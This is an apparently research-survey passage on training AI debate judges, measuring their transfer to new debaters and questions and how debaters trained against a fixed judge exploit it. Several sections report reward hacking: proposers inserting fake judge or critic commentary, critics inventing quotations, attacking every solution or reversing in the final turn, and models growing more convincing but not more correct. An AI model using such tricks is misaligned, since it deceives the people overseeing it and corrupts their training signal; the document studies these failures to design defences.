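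Asking the same judge before and after each debate gives its accuracy without and with the debate. Carro and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4 judges holding planted beliefs, whose accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.5% to 48%. This overall average hid most of the consultant's influence, because accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges with true beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% among those with false beliefs.

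A before-and-after test doesn't replace a separately trained blind judge, because a fine-tuned judge may do badly before it sees the transcript if it has never had to answer without one. The test does show which verdicts the debate changed and whether the changes were improvements. When Elasky and colleagues added rebuttals to the debates that Qwen3-4B judged, 132 of its 988 verdicts changed, so it was clearly responding to the rebuttals, but its error rate fell by only 0.2 points.

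## Whether a trained judge transfers to new debaters and questions

A judge can beat its blind control and still fail with a new debater, depending on what it learned from the training transcripts. If it learned to weigh arguments, it should do well with any debater. If it learned how particular debaters sound when they are wrong, it will do well only with debaters who sound similar. If it memorised the answers to the training questions, those answers will help only when the same questions come up again.

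Testing a trained judge on new questions rules out memorised answers, but the judge may still rely on quirks of the debaters it was trained on. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives an extreme example from a related task, in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. The creators of one benchmark had produced the failures by inserting an error into each run. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs of a text game. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small Qwen models on these logs. On tasks outside the training set, the models named the right step 99.7–100% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

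Xu and Gao then filled in the missing reasoning after the error, leaving the faulty step in place. Across two training runs for each model, the 1.5B judges lost 98 and 99 points, and the 8B judges lost 36 and 31. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points, and the 8B model lost only 4.5 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judges had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, and an ordinary test on new tasks would not have revealed this.

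### A crossed test

An experiment can separate the three kinds of learning by using two debater models, X and Y, that differ as much as possible. Each model debates the same training questions against a copy of itself. One judge trains on X's debates and another on Y's. Both judges then evaluate new debates by each model, half on the training questions and half on questions neither judge has seen.

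The accuracies in this table are invented, based on the assumptions that Y's debates are four points harder to judge than X's and that a blind judge scores 68% on unseen questions and 70% on seen ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Real skill, unseen questions (%) | Real skill, seen questions (%) | Style fitting, unseen questions (%) | Style fitting, seen questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 80 | 82 | 80 | 82 |
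| X | Y | 76 | 78 | 66 | 68 |
| Y | X | 80 | 82 | 70 | 72 |
| Y | Y | 76 | 78 | 76 | 78 |

A judge that has learned to judge debates well and one that has only learned its training debater's style get the same scores on that debater's debates, so the usual held-out test can't distinguish them. Testing on one new debater isn't enough either, because scores also depend on how hard each debater's debates are to judge. The skilled judge trained on debater X scores 80% on X's debates and 76% on debater Y's, only because Y's are harder.

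Using all four combinations removes this problem. Write a(X→Y) for the accuracy of a judge trained on X and tested on Y. Suppose this accuracy is the sum of how good the judge's training was, how easy the test debates are, and a bonus f that applies only when the judge trained on the debater it is judging. Then

f = ½[a(X→X) + a(Y→Y)] − ½[a(X→Y) + a(Y→X)].

Each judge and each debater appears once on each side of the subtraction, so judge quality and debater difficulty cancel, leaving only the familiarity bonus. On unseen questions, this bonus is 78 − 78 = 0 points for the skilled judges and 78 − 68 = 10 points for the style-fitting ones. With unfamiliar debaters, the skilled judges still beat the blind judge by ten points on average, while the style-fitting judges only match it.

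The gap in a trained judge's accuracy between questions it saw in training and new ones measures how much it benefits from memorised answers. Subtracting the same gap for an untrained judge corrects for any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. A memorised answer helps the judge whoever is debating, so the gap should remain when the debater changes.

The crossed test can't detect a judging habit that works on both debaters. Two chat models from the same company might hedge the same way when arguing for something false, and a judge that had learned to notice this would look skilled. X and Y should therefore be as different as possible, for example a language model and a group of people.

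### Judges of answer pairs

No published debate study appears to have tested a trained judge on every combination of familiar and new debaters and questions. The best controlled evidence comes from *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, by Singh, Xu and colleagues. Their judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. No debaters argued for either answer, so the results apply to debate only by analogy.

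Singh and colleagues sorted nine open-weight models into a weak and a strong group by how often a single attempt solved a problem from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The weak models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B) solved 17–26%, and the strong models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B, Gemma-3-12B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B) solved 42–50%. Each training set contained answers from three models in one group, and the weak and strong sets covered the same questions. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed just by learning which model is usually right.

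The three judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. For training data, GPT-4o wrote several verdicts on each pair, with explanations. Singh and colleagues compared three recipes:

- Supervised fine-tuning on the explanations that led to the correct verdict.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of an explanation with the correct verdict relative to one with the wrong verdict.
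- Both losses together, with equal weight.

A judge counted as right on a pair only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for Mistral-24B with both losses.

| Trained on answers from | Tested on answers from | Unseen questions (%) | Seen questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Weak models | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| Untrained | Strong models | 38.0 | 37.7 |
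| Weak models | Weak models | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Weak models | Strong models | 65.2 | 71.9 |
| Strong models | Weak models | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| Strong models | Strong models | 71.1 | 81.3 |

Singh and colleagues summarise such scores with five differences. The next table gives the range of each difference over all judges and recipes, for DeepScaleR and for the MMLU-Pro exam questions. For MMLU-Pro, the researchers trained only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. Except in the last row, all scores are for unseen questions.

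| Measure | Definition | DeepScaleR (points) | MMLU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | a(weak→strong) − a(weak→weak) | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Refresh advantage | a(strong→strong) − a(weak→strong) | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Backward compatibility | a(strong→weak) − a(weak→weak) | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Compatibility shift | a(strong→weak) − a(strong→strong) | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
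| Question generalization | unseen − seen questions, familiar models | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

#### How much depends on familiar models

In the future-proofing figures, every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, but so did the untrained judges. On DeepScaleR, the trained judges lost 3.6 points on average and the untrained ones 3.5, so the drop is almost no evidence of style fitting or of anything else training taught them.

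Strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models that had not been trained as judges to check single solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, whereas a stronger model tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

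The crossed comparison avoids this confusion. The familiarity bonus is half the difference between refresh advantage and backward compatibility. On DeepScaleR, the nine bonuses range from 1.1 to 4.4 points and average 2.6. The largest is for the Mistral-24B judge in the table. With 2,500 pairs per test, each bonus has a standard error of up to one point, so the smallest could be due to chance. But all nine are positive, which strongly suggests that these judges learned something specific to the models they trained on.

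Much of what the judges learned also transferred. Training on weak models' answers raised the Mistral-24B judge's score on strong models' answers from 38.0% to 65.2%, and training on the strong answers themselves raised it to 71.1%. Training on weak answers therefore gave 82% of the improvement that training on strong answers did. This share was at least three quarters in eight of the nine cases, and 47% in the other, Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. Some of the improvement may come from judges choosing more consistently when the answers swap places, which isn't quite the same as better reasoning but is still useful with a new model.

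On MMLU-Pro, the familiarity bonus averaged only 1.0 point. Singh and colleagues suggest that changing models matters less for questions that depend on knowledge than for difficult mathematics. That may be right, but the MMLU-Pro judges were also trained on 10,000 examples instead of 70,000, so they had less data from which to learn any model's habits.

#### How much depends on familiar questions

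On DeepScaleR, trained judges scored 4.9 points lower on average on unseen questions than on new answers to training questions. The gap was at most 1.7 points for untrained judges, so most of the 4.9-point gap must come from training. The trained judges most likely remembered final answers. Every training pair shows which final answer is right, and that answer stays the same when another model attempts the problem.

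The cross-model scores support this. The Mistral-24B judge trained on strong models' answers scored 7.2 points higher on seen questions than on unseen ones, even when weak models wrote the answers. Supervised fine-tuning usually produced the smallest gap, but its judges also tended to be less accurate, so it may just have taught them less overall.

The accuracy a judge gains from training on the same questions it is tested on doesn't help with the questions people most want to use it on, because nobody has the answers to train on. On these mathematics problems, that gain was also larger than the gain from judging familiar debaters. A team that tests its judge on new debates about old questions could therefore overestimate its accuracy by more than if it had tested only with familiar debaters.

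#### Replacing or updating a judge

Judges trained on strong models' answers scored an average of 4.1 points higher on strong models' answers than judges trained on weak models' answers, and 1.1 points lower on weak models' answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on newer models' answers can usually replace an older judge, which seems right.

They also updated the old judge by training it for one more pass on strong models' answers, but only with DPO and DeepScaleR. The table gives accuracy on strong models' answers to unseen questions.

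| Judge | Old judge, weak answers only (%) | Old judge, updated on strong answers (%) | New judge, strong answers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the update removes most of the benefit of training a new judge, but their own scores contradict this. The near-zero differences they cite for two of the judges are between the updated judge and the old one, which means the update hardly helped. The updated judges still scored 3.7 to 4.3 points lower than a new judge.

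The updated judges had a smaller gap in accuracy between weak and strong answers, which Singh and colleagues count as better adaptation. For Ministral-8B, however, the gap shrank only because its accuracy on weak answers fell from 56.4% to 55.3%. The comparison is a little unfair to the updated judges, because they were trained on the strong answers for one pass and the new judges for three. Letting the update move the judge further from its starting point helped Llama-3.1-8B slightly but made the other two models worse.

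### Evidence from debates

Debate studies have tested trained judges on unfamiliar debaters but have not made the comparisons needed to isolate the effect of familiarity. George and colleagues used a GPT-3.5 judge, fine-tuned on GPT-4o debates, to judge debaters of different strengths. Its accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. This is encouraging because it suggests that better debaters make the truth easier to find.

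Julian Michael, who had worked on the human debates at New York University, objected in the comments that accuracy might have risen with debater skill because the more skilled debaters more closely resembled the training data. The judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates, so it should be most accurate on those, less accurate on GPT-4o mini's and least accurate on GPT-3.5's. Michael found it harder to explain why Elo also followed the expected order, and thought the judge might have learned something meaningful, but was unsure.

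The reply was that the debaters' Elo ratings stay roughly the same when an untrained judge picks the winners. One could therefore use an untrained judge to calculate Elo, train a separate judge on each debater's own transcripts, and get roughly the same graph without the problem of unfamiliar debates.

The Elo part of this reply answers only half of the objection. It shows that GPT-4o is more persuasive than GPT-3.5, not just more familiar to the judge. But Michael was mainly concerned about accuracy, and the accuracies in the graph still came from a judge trained on GPT-4o.

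Training a separate judge for each debater would keep familiarity with particular debaters from skewing a comparison of judge accuracy, and the published results seem to provide part of this comparison. GPT-3.5 judges were least accurate on debates between copies of GPT-3.5 and most accurate on GPT-4o's best-of-4 debates, a difference of 5.45 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. If each judge was trained on the kind of debate it was tested on, familiarity can't explain the difference, so stronger debaters probably do produce more useful debates for a judge trained on them.

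This doesn't tell us whether a judge can assess a debater it wasn't trained on. Finding out would require training a judge on GPT-3.5 debates and testing it on GPT-4o debates, and the reverse. Michael's objection therefore remains unresolved for the original graph. It is also plausible, since the average familiarity bonus for answer pairs was 2.6 points and the whole gain from ordinary GPT-4o debates was about four.

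Michael also said the results would have been stronger if best-of-4 had shown the expected pattern. Best-of-4 is a good test because GPT-4o still writes the speeches, so their style should be about equally familiar while their quality improves. The best-of-4 debaters did not get a higher Elo, although the team replied that the difference was within the confidence intervals. Accuracy rose by two points, about one standard error, so the test is inconclusive.

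#### The consultant the judge didn't believe

Arnesen and colleagues did not train their judge on transcripts from any of the Llama models it had to assess. Its 36% acceptance rate for the first consultant could therefore be due to weak arguments or to the judge's unfamiliarity with that model.

The figure is consistent with either explanation, because a judge should doubt a consultant who offers poor evidence. A follow-up experiment could have GPT-4-Turbo reword the Llama consultant's speeches without changing their claims or quotations. If the judge's acceptance rate then rose from 36% to about half, the wording was the problem, and if it stayed at 36%, the content was. When Xu and Gao reworded the faulty step in agent logs without changing its claims, the accuracy of the two untrained judges they tested barely changed.

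The same judge did better on debates, averaging 77% accuracy over all stages of the debaters' training, compared with 68% for consultancy. Part of the reason may be that a general distrust of unfamiliar speakers cancels out when both sides are copies of one model. Suppose an unfamiliar style takes 0.6 off the judge's log-odds that a speaker is right. The judge's confidence in a consultant could then fall from 60% to 45%, which would change the verdict. In a debate between two copies, both sides would lose the same amount, so the verdict would stay the same.

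This protection doesn't apply when two different models debate each other. A judge biased towards a familiar style would then favour the model that sounds more like its training transcripts, and the Elo ratings would partly measure that similarity. Researchers who use a trained judge to rank debaters should check the ranking with an untrained judge, as George and colleagues did.

### One debater, several debaters or regular retraining

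If a judge will face only one debater, the simplest choice is to train it only on that debater's transcripts. The judge then benefits fully from familiarity with the debater, and every labelled transcript is relevant. George and colleagues got their positive results by training on a single debater model, while their attempt to mix debaters of different skill failed. If the future debater is unknown, the answer-pair results suggest training on the strongest model available, since training on strong answers hurt performance on weak ones only slightly.

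A varied training pool makes more sense if several debaters will use the judge, or if nobody knows what the next one will sound like. If the judge learns a habit that catches one model's false claims, that habit is less useful when several models supply the transcripts. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026) supports this idea in the related problem of detecting AI-written text. It describes detectors trained on 12,000 examples from two to five model families, then tested on other families. With the number of examples fixed, the paper's own method improved as the number of families grew. The method's lead over an ordinary BERT classifier on one unseen family rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, so the ordinary classifier must have benefited less from the added variety.

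The pool of debaters used to train a judge should probably vary more in style than in skill, because weak debates may teach the judge that speeches aren't worth reading. Copies of the same model should also debate each other. Otherwise the judge can learn which model tends to be right and ignore its arguments. A small pool won't remove the problem completely, since Singh and colleagues found a familiarity bonus even with three models in each training set.

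Wang and colleagues trained their scam-video judge on a mixed pool of debates, some written by GPT-5.5 and some by the fine-tuned model that would argue in the finished system. That model might argue unusually well about videos it had been trained on, and the judge would then train on better debates than it would later see. To avoid this, they split the training videos in half, trained one debater on each half, and had each debater argue only about the other half. The approach is sensible and easy to copy, but they did not compare it with a simpler pool, so its benefit is unknown.

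Regular retraining has the strongest support from the answer-pair experiments, where training on newer models' answers improved accuracy on those models in every case. Training a new judge also worked better than a short update. Retraining mainly requires new transcripts, plus new human verdicts if those are the labels. The benefit ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points, so measuring how much accuracy the current judge has lost is worthwhile before replacing it. With 400 labelled debates by the new debater, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of two points, which is precise enough to detect a large drop but not a small one. A drop could also occur just because the new debater's mistakes are harder to catch, so an untrained judge should read the same debates for comparison.

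A change in the debate format is another reason to retrain. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) compared four fine-tuned judges on each other's tasks, such as choosing between two answers or grading one. Each was about as good as GPT-4 in the format it was trained on and much worse in the others. A judge trained on two simultaneous speeches per side may therefore need new transcripts before it can assess a debate between a proposer and a critic, even if the debaters are the same models.

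## What happens when debaters are trained against a fixed judge

Training a debater against a fixed judge rewards it for finding arguments that mislead the judge, which a debater without that training would use only by chance. Suppose that one in every 100 speeches a debater could write for the wrong side would fool the judge. On ordinary transcripts, the judge errs in 1% of such debates. If the debater samples 100 speeches and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the chance that at least one fools the judge is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Reinforcement learning goes further because it makes those speeches more common and can carry a trick from one question to the next.

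A judge that does well on held-out transcripts can therefore still be a poor source of reward. But training also rewards sound arguments, and each debater's opponent has a reason to expose tricks. Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, to find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents this.

### Debaters trained against a fine-tuned judge

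In these experiments, only Arnesen and colleagues used a frozen judge that had been trained on debates. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to make the judge. For the debaters, they first trained copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters. They then trained the debaters with DPO, which made the better of two speeches for the same side of the same question more likely.

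To get these comparisons, one debater wrote two opening speeches, then two second speeches after each opening. The judge scored all four resulting debates. Each second speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the debater's side, and each opening's score was the average over the two debates that followed it. For example, if the judge's final confidence was 0.9 and 0.7 in the debates after one opening, and 0.65 and 0.55 in those after the other, the openings scored 0.8 and 0.6.

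Ordinary DPO would record only that the first opening was better. Arnesen and colleagues instead turned the difference into a preference probability,

P = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁))),

where r₀ and r₁ are the two rewards and γ is a scale, which they set to 7 for debate. The example gives 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)) = 80%. Rewards of 0.61 and 0.60 would give only 52%.

The target also limits how far one comparison moves the debater. DPO measures a model's preference by how much its odds of writing one speech over the other have changed since this training began. At the strength setting in this experiment (0.5), the model reaches an 80% target when those odds have shifted by a factor of e^(1.4/0.5), or about 16. Ordinary DPO uses a target of 100%, which no finite shift can reach, so it keeps increasing the odds even when the judge barely preferred one speech. Graded targets are therefore safer with an imperfect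 judge, and they also produced stronger debaters. Models trained with two graded variants, based on the logarithm and the log-odds of the judge's confidence, won 67% and 71% of debates against a model trained with ordinary DPO. The version that uses the confidence itself narrowly beat both.

| Result | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate before DPO | 31% | 36% |
| Win rate after DPO | 67% | 50% |
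| Change in judge accuracy | +4 points | No clear trend |
| Change in quoted words | +96% | −70%, barely significant |
| Correlation between win rates under the trained judge and under an untrained GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The debaters' win rates measure how often they beat an average checkpoint from the same training, while the consultants' measure how often the judge accepted their answers. The judge became more accurate even though it had never trained on these debaters' transcripts and the debaters got no reward for making it accurate.

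The extra quotations are the most likely reason for the four-point gain, since each one let the judge see more of the hidden story. Replies seem to have mattered little, because the judge was just as accurate when each side gave a single speech without replying to the other. It was also right 75% of the time when it read speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's, compared with 77% for debate. The gain may therefore not carry over to questions where the judge can already see everything.

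The trained consultants, by contrast, repeated themselves. In the final model's second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first. This persuaded the judge they were trained against much more than it persuaded GPT-4o, which suggests the consultants had adapted to the quirks of one judge. The debaters' win rates under the two judges rose and fell together, so the debaters had probably learned something more general.

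A model can learn to convince judges it wasn't trained against without becoming more truthful. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about mathematics answers, without a debate. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were right throughout. Other judges also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. A high correlation between two judges could therefore come from a weakness they share, especially when both come from the same company, as in the debate experiment. The rise in judge accuracy in that experiment is better evidence that the debaters improved.

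The training was also fairly light, with two rounds of DPO on an 8B model. A judge that withstands it might still fail against a stronger debater or one trained for longer.

### A critic against an untrained judge

In 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The model wrote solutions as the proposer and, in the debate runs, also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The proposer's reward was the share of the judge's votes for its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

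They measured the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A failing judge can still have high accuracy. If 73% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts 95% of solutions at random is correct in 0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.05 = 71% of cases, but its MCC is 0.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the proposer's accuracy peaked early and then declined. The proposer had learned to insert text made to look like commentary from the judge or the critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

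With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher peak and remained there. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap to the model trained on correct answers, (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6). The stability matters more than this small gain of two points, because a team without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

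The critic was less impressive. It sometimes pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of the problem. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. Telling it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it earned reward only from rejections. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's solutions.

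The good results also depended on a word limit for critiques, which ranged from 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, after which the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with a less reassuring concurrent experiment, which trained copies of Qwen3-30B on easier competition problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker of two judges. The proposer's accuracy rose, and with the weaker judge it ended above that of a proposer trained without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. When the critic had two turns, it endorsed the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. Using a stronger judge slowed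 the rise in rejections of correct solutions but didn't prevent it. The published curves come from a single random seed, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

The proposer was able to improve while its judge got worse because reinforcement learning compares a solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem, so only the difference matters. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later, under harsher criticism, accepts 20% and 5%. The judge then rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still earns 0.15 more than a wrong one on average. This training signal is a quarter of its original size, but it still favors correct solutions. If the critic got the judge to reject every solution, the signal would disappear.

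### Task difficulty, judge strength and limits on the critic

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one judge held up better.

The debaters in the concurrent experiment could already solve nearly all of their problems before training. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that attacks only real errors wins 5% of its debates, and it can win more only by getting correct solutions rejected. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so their critic had more real errors to find. They also suspect that the other team capped its model's reasoning at 768 tokens because the problems were too easy. In that case, part of the rise in accuracy may just be the proposer learning to finish within the cap.

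The judges differed too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could solve about 67% of the test problems alone, slightly more than the proposer could at the start of training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened it by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply did not improve accuracy with the standard judge, but with the weakened judge it brought accuracy nearly back to the standard level.

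*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small proposers on school mathematics without a critic. Late in training, a 1.5B Qwen judge accepted 98–99% of wrong answers, while a 7B judge from the same family accepted 47–54%. Size alone did not reliably predict how often a judge was fooled, since three judges with 7–8B parameters from different families accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the same small proposer's wrong answers. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less, which is mildly encouraging for judge training because it aims to improve that ability. But even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and no proposer's accuracy clearly improved.

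The word limit is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic dominate the game without one. The concurrent experiment allowed critiques of up to 768 tokens, several times as long as theirs. The two sets of results agree more than their conclusions suggest, since in both the proposer improved and a critic allowed to write enough learned to exploit the judge. Neither team varied difficulty, judge and word limit separately, so we can't say how much each contributed.

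### What optimising each player adds

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to put pressure on each player separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker open-weight model judged the results. If one ranks N solutions from worst to best by the judge's score, and draws n of them with replacement, the best of the n is the solution with rank k with probability

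(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random draw. The ranking is reversed for the critic, whose goal is to get the judge to reject the solution. One can therefore increase n separately for the proposer and the critic without generating new samples.

Selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles. On programming questions, the same selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, which is judge hacking without any training. Adding an unselected critique counteracted this on programming questions and also helped on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. A reply from the proposer helped on programming questions and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

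The main comparison used only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from better critics. Stronger selection of critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, because the selected critics computed an input that made the program fail. On another question, no critic could find such an input, and selection made the result worse.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without a critic. They concluded that the critic has to train along with the proposer. The results may differ because best-of-N only chooses among existing solutions, whereas a proposer in a long training run can learn to write solutions that a fixed critic handles badly, and reuse the method on every question. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that optimising the critic may help only once the proposer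 has begun to exploit the unoptimised one. The two results would then be compatible, because adding a critic would produce the initial gain and training it would preserve that gain.

Best-of-N can also test a newly trained judge with little compute. If the judge's approval rises with n while accuracy falls, the judge isn't ready to supply rewards. A judge that passes may still fail during reinforcement learning, which can find speeches that would almost never appear among 50 samples.

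### Errors that a training set should cover

Debates from before debate training are a poor guide to the mistakes the judge will make later. When debate helped the untrained judges in Elasky and colleagues' work, those judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the concurrent debate experiment, training made rejecting correct solutions the main problem. A judge fine-tuned on early debates could learn that objections are usually sound, which would soon stop being true as the critic learns to object to everything.

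A training set can't include every trick, so it helps to know which ones the debaters will find first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with a small model that answered mathematics problems for seven judges, without a critic. They measured how often the model produced each type of flawed answer before training and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of answers per training step to get the flaw's "exposure". With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.2% of answers and gets past the judge 95% of the time has an exposure of only 0.5.

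Debaters exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that flaw in only six of the 12. Auditing a judge for its worst errors is therefore not enough, because debaters may rarely produce the speeches that trigger them. The researchers planted the flaws through fine-tuning because the original model almost never showed them. Flaws that arise naturally may be harder to predict.

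In four further runs, each time Lyu and colleagues blocked a flaw with a rule, the model exploited another. In several other runs, the model later moved from its first flaw to one that the judge accepted more often. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these problems, a flawed answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

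This is a reason to collect a debate judge's training transcripts from a short trial run in which debaters train against it. Speeches that won for the wrong side show which errors the debaters can lead the judge into, and the correct answers can serve as labels. The data should include many hard questions, and each persuasive habit should appear equally often with right and wrong conclusions. If every harsh critique in the data is unfounded, the judge will learn to dismiss harsh critiques, including valid ones.

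Some evidence suggests that this kind of training works for models that score plain answers. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained on the scores of adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point than policies trained on the ordinary reward model. Another model also preferred their answers, though it may have shared some of the reward models' weaknesses. More intensive adversarial training brought no significant further benefit. No one has tried the equivalent with a frozen debate judge. One could also repeat the process while the debaters train, but that would mean updating the judge.

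### Errors that a change of rules handles better

When a simple rule could prevent an error, using the rule takes fewer resources than correcting the error with training data. The table pairs each type of exploit from the debate experiments with possible remedies.

| What misleads the judge | Training examples that might help | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Length and emphasis | Long and short critiques of both right and wrong solutions | Word limit |
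| Invented quotations | Critiques that misquote a correct solution | Software that checks each quotation |
| False claims of an error | Claims that the judge can test against the solution | A reply from the proposer |
| A reversal in the final turn | Debates in which the critic changes sides, with and without good reason | Simultaneous closing statements |
| Text that poses as the judge's | Wrong solutions that contain such text | Clear marks for who wrote each passage |
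| Trivial objections to wording | Correct solutions with only trivial objections | No obvious rule |

The training experiments have already used several of these rules. Arnesen and colleagues marked genuine quotations and had both sides speak simultaneously, while Kenton and colleagues used the word limit and, in some runs, allowed a reply. The case for training the judge is clearest for trivial objections, because recognising that an objection doesn't matter takes judgement. False claims of an error need both rules and training, since a reply helps only if the judge checks who is right.

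Rules such as word limits also have drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. A trained judge would be useful if it allowed critics to write more. One could test this by gradually raising the word limit with a trained and an untrained judge and comparing the lengths at which the proposer's accuracy starts to fall.

Another rule is to make the judge solve the problem before it considers the proposed answer. In Zhou's experiments, this cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer while it checked the proposal did not work. A judge that answers independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here.

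That protection is weaker on the questions where people most want debate. By the same reasoning, a judge that can solve only 40% of the problems could accept up to 60% of wrong answers. It would also reject about 60% of correct ones, because it could not reproduce them.

A diverse panel of judges might also reduce the risk, described in theoretical work cited by Carro and colleagues, that systematic judge errors let dishonest debaters win. The gain may be small if the judges share weaknesses. Zhou required judges from three model families to agree before accepting an answer, and they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. Those judges saw no opposing arguments, so a panel that reads a debate might do better.

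### How much damage a few wrong verdicts can do

A judge will still make some errors, whatever the training set and rules. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, prove that even a few such errors can cause many mistakes. In their model, two debaters propose answers to each question in a series, exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict, but they never see the correct answer. They know what kinds of judge are possible but not which one they face.

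Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when every verdict is sound. The proof constructs cases in which k corrupted verdicts force any learner to make on the order of d × k mistakes. When a learner sees labels directly, the corresponding bound is k plus terms of order √(kd) and d. If d = 20 and k = 100, the two bounds are about 2,000 and 165 mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

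In one of their examples, the correct answer is the same for every question, but the debaters don't know which of two answers it is. Each question has four possible combinations of arguments. One of them leads even a sound judge to the wrong verdict, and the debaters can't tell which, so a quarter of the verdicts are wrong. The debaters can still learn the answer from the majority of verdicts, and they make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however many questions follow.

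Now suppose that the verdict is also corrupted in a random third of the rounds, so that it is wrong whatever the debaters argue. The share of wrong verdicts becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2. The verdicts are then no better than coin flips, and over 3k rounds the debaters make about 1.5k mistakes by guessing. If they saw labels directly and a third were wrong, most of the labels would still be right and the debaters would soon learn the answer.

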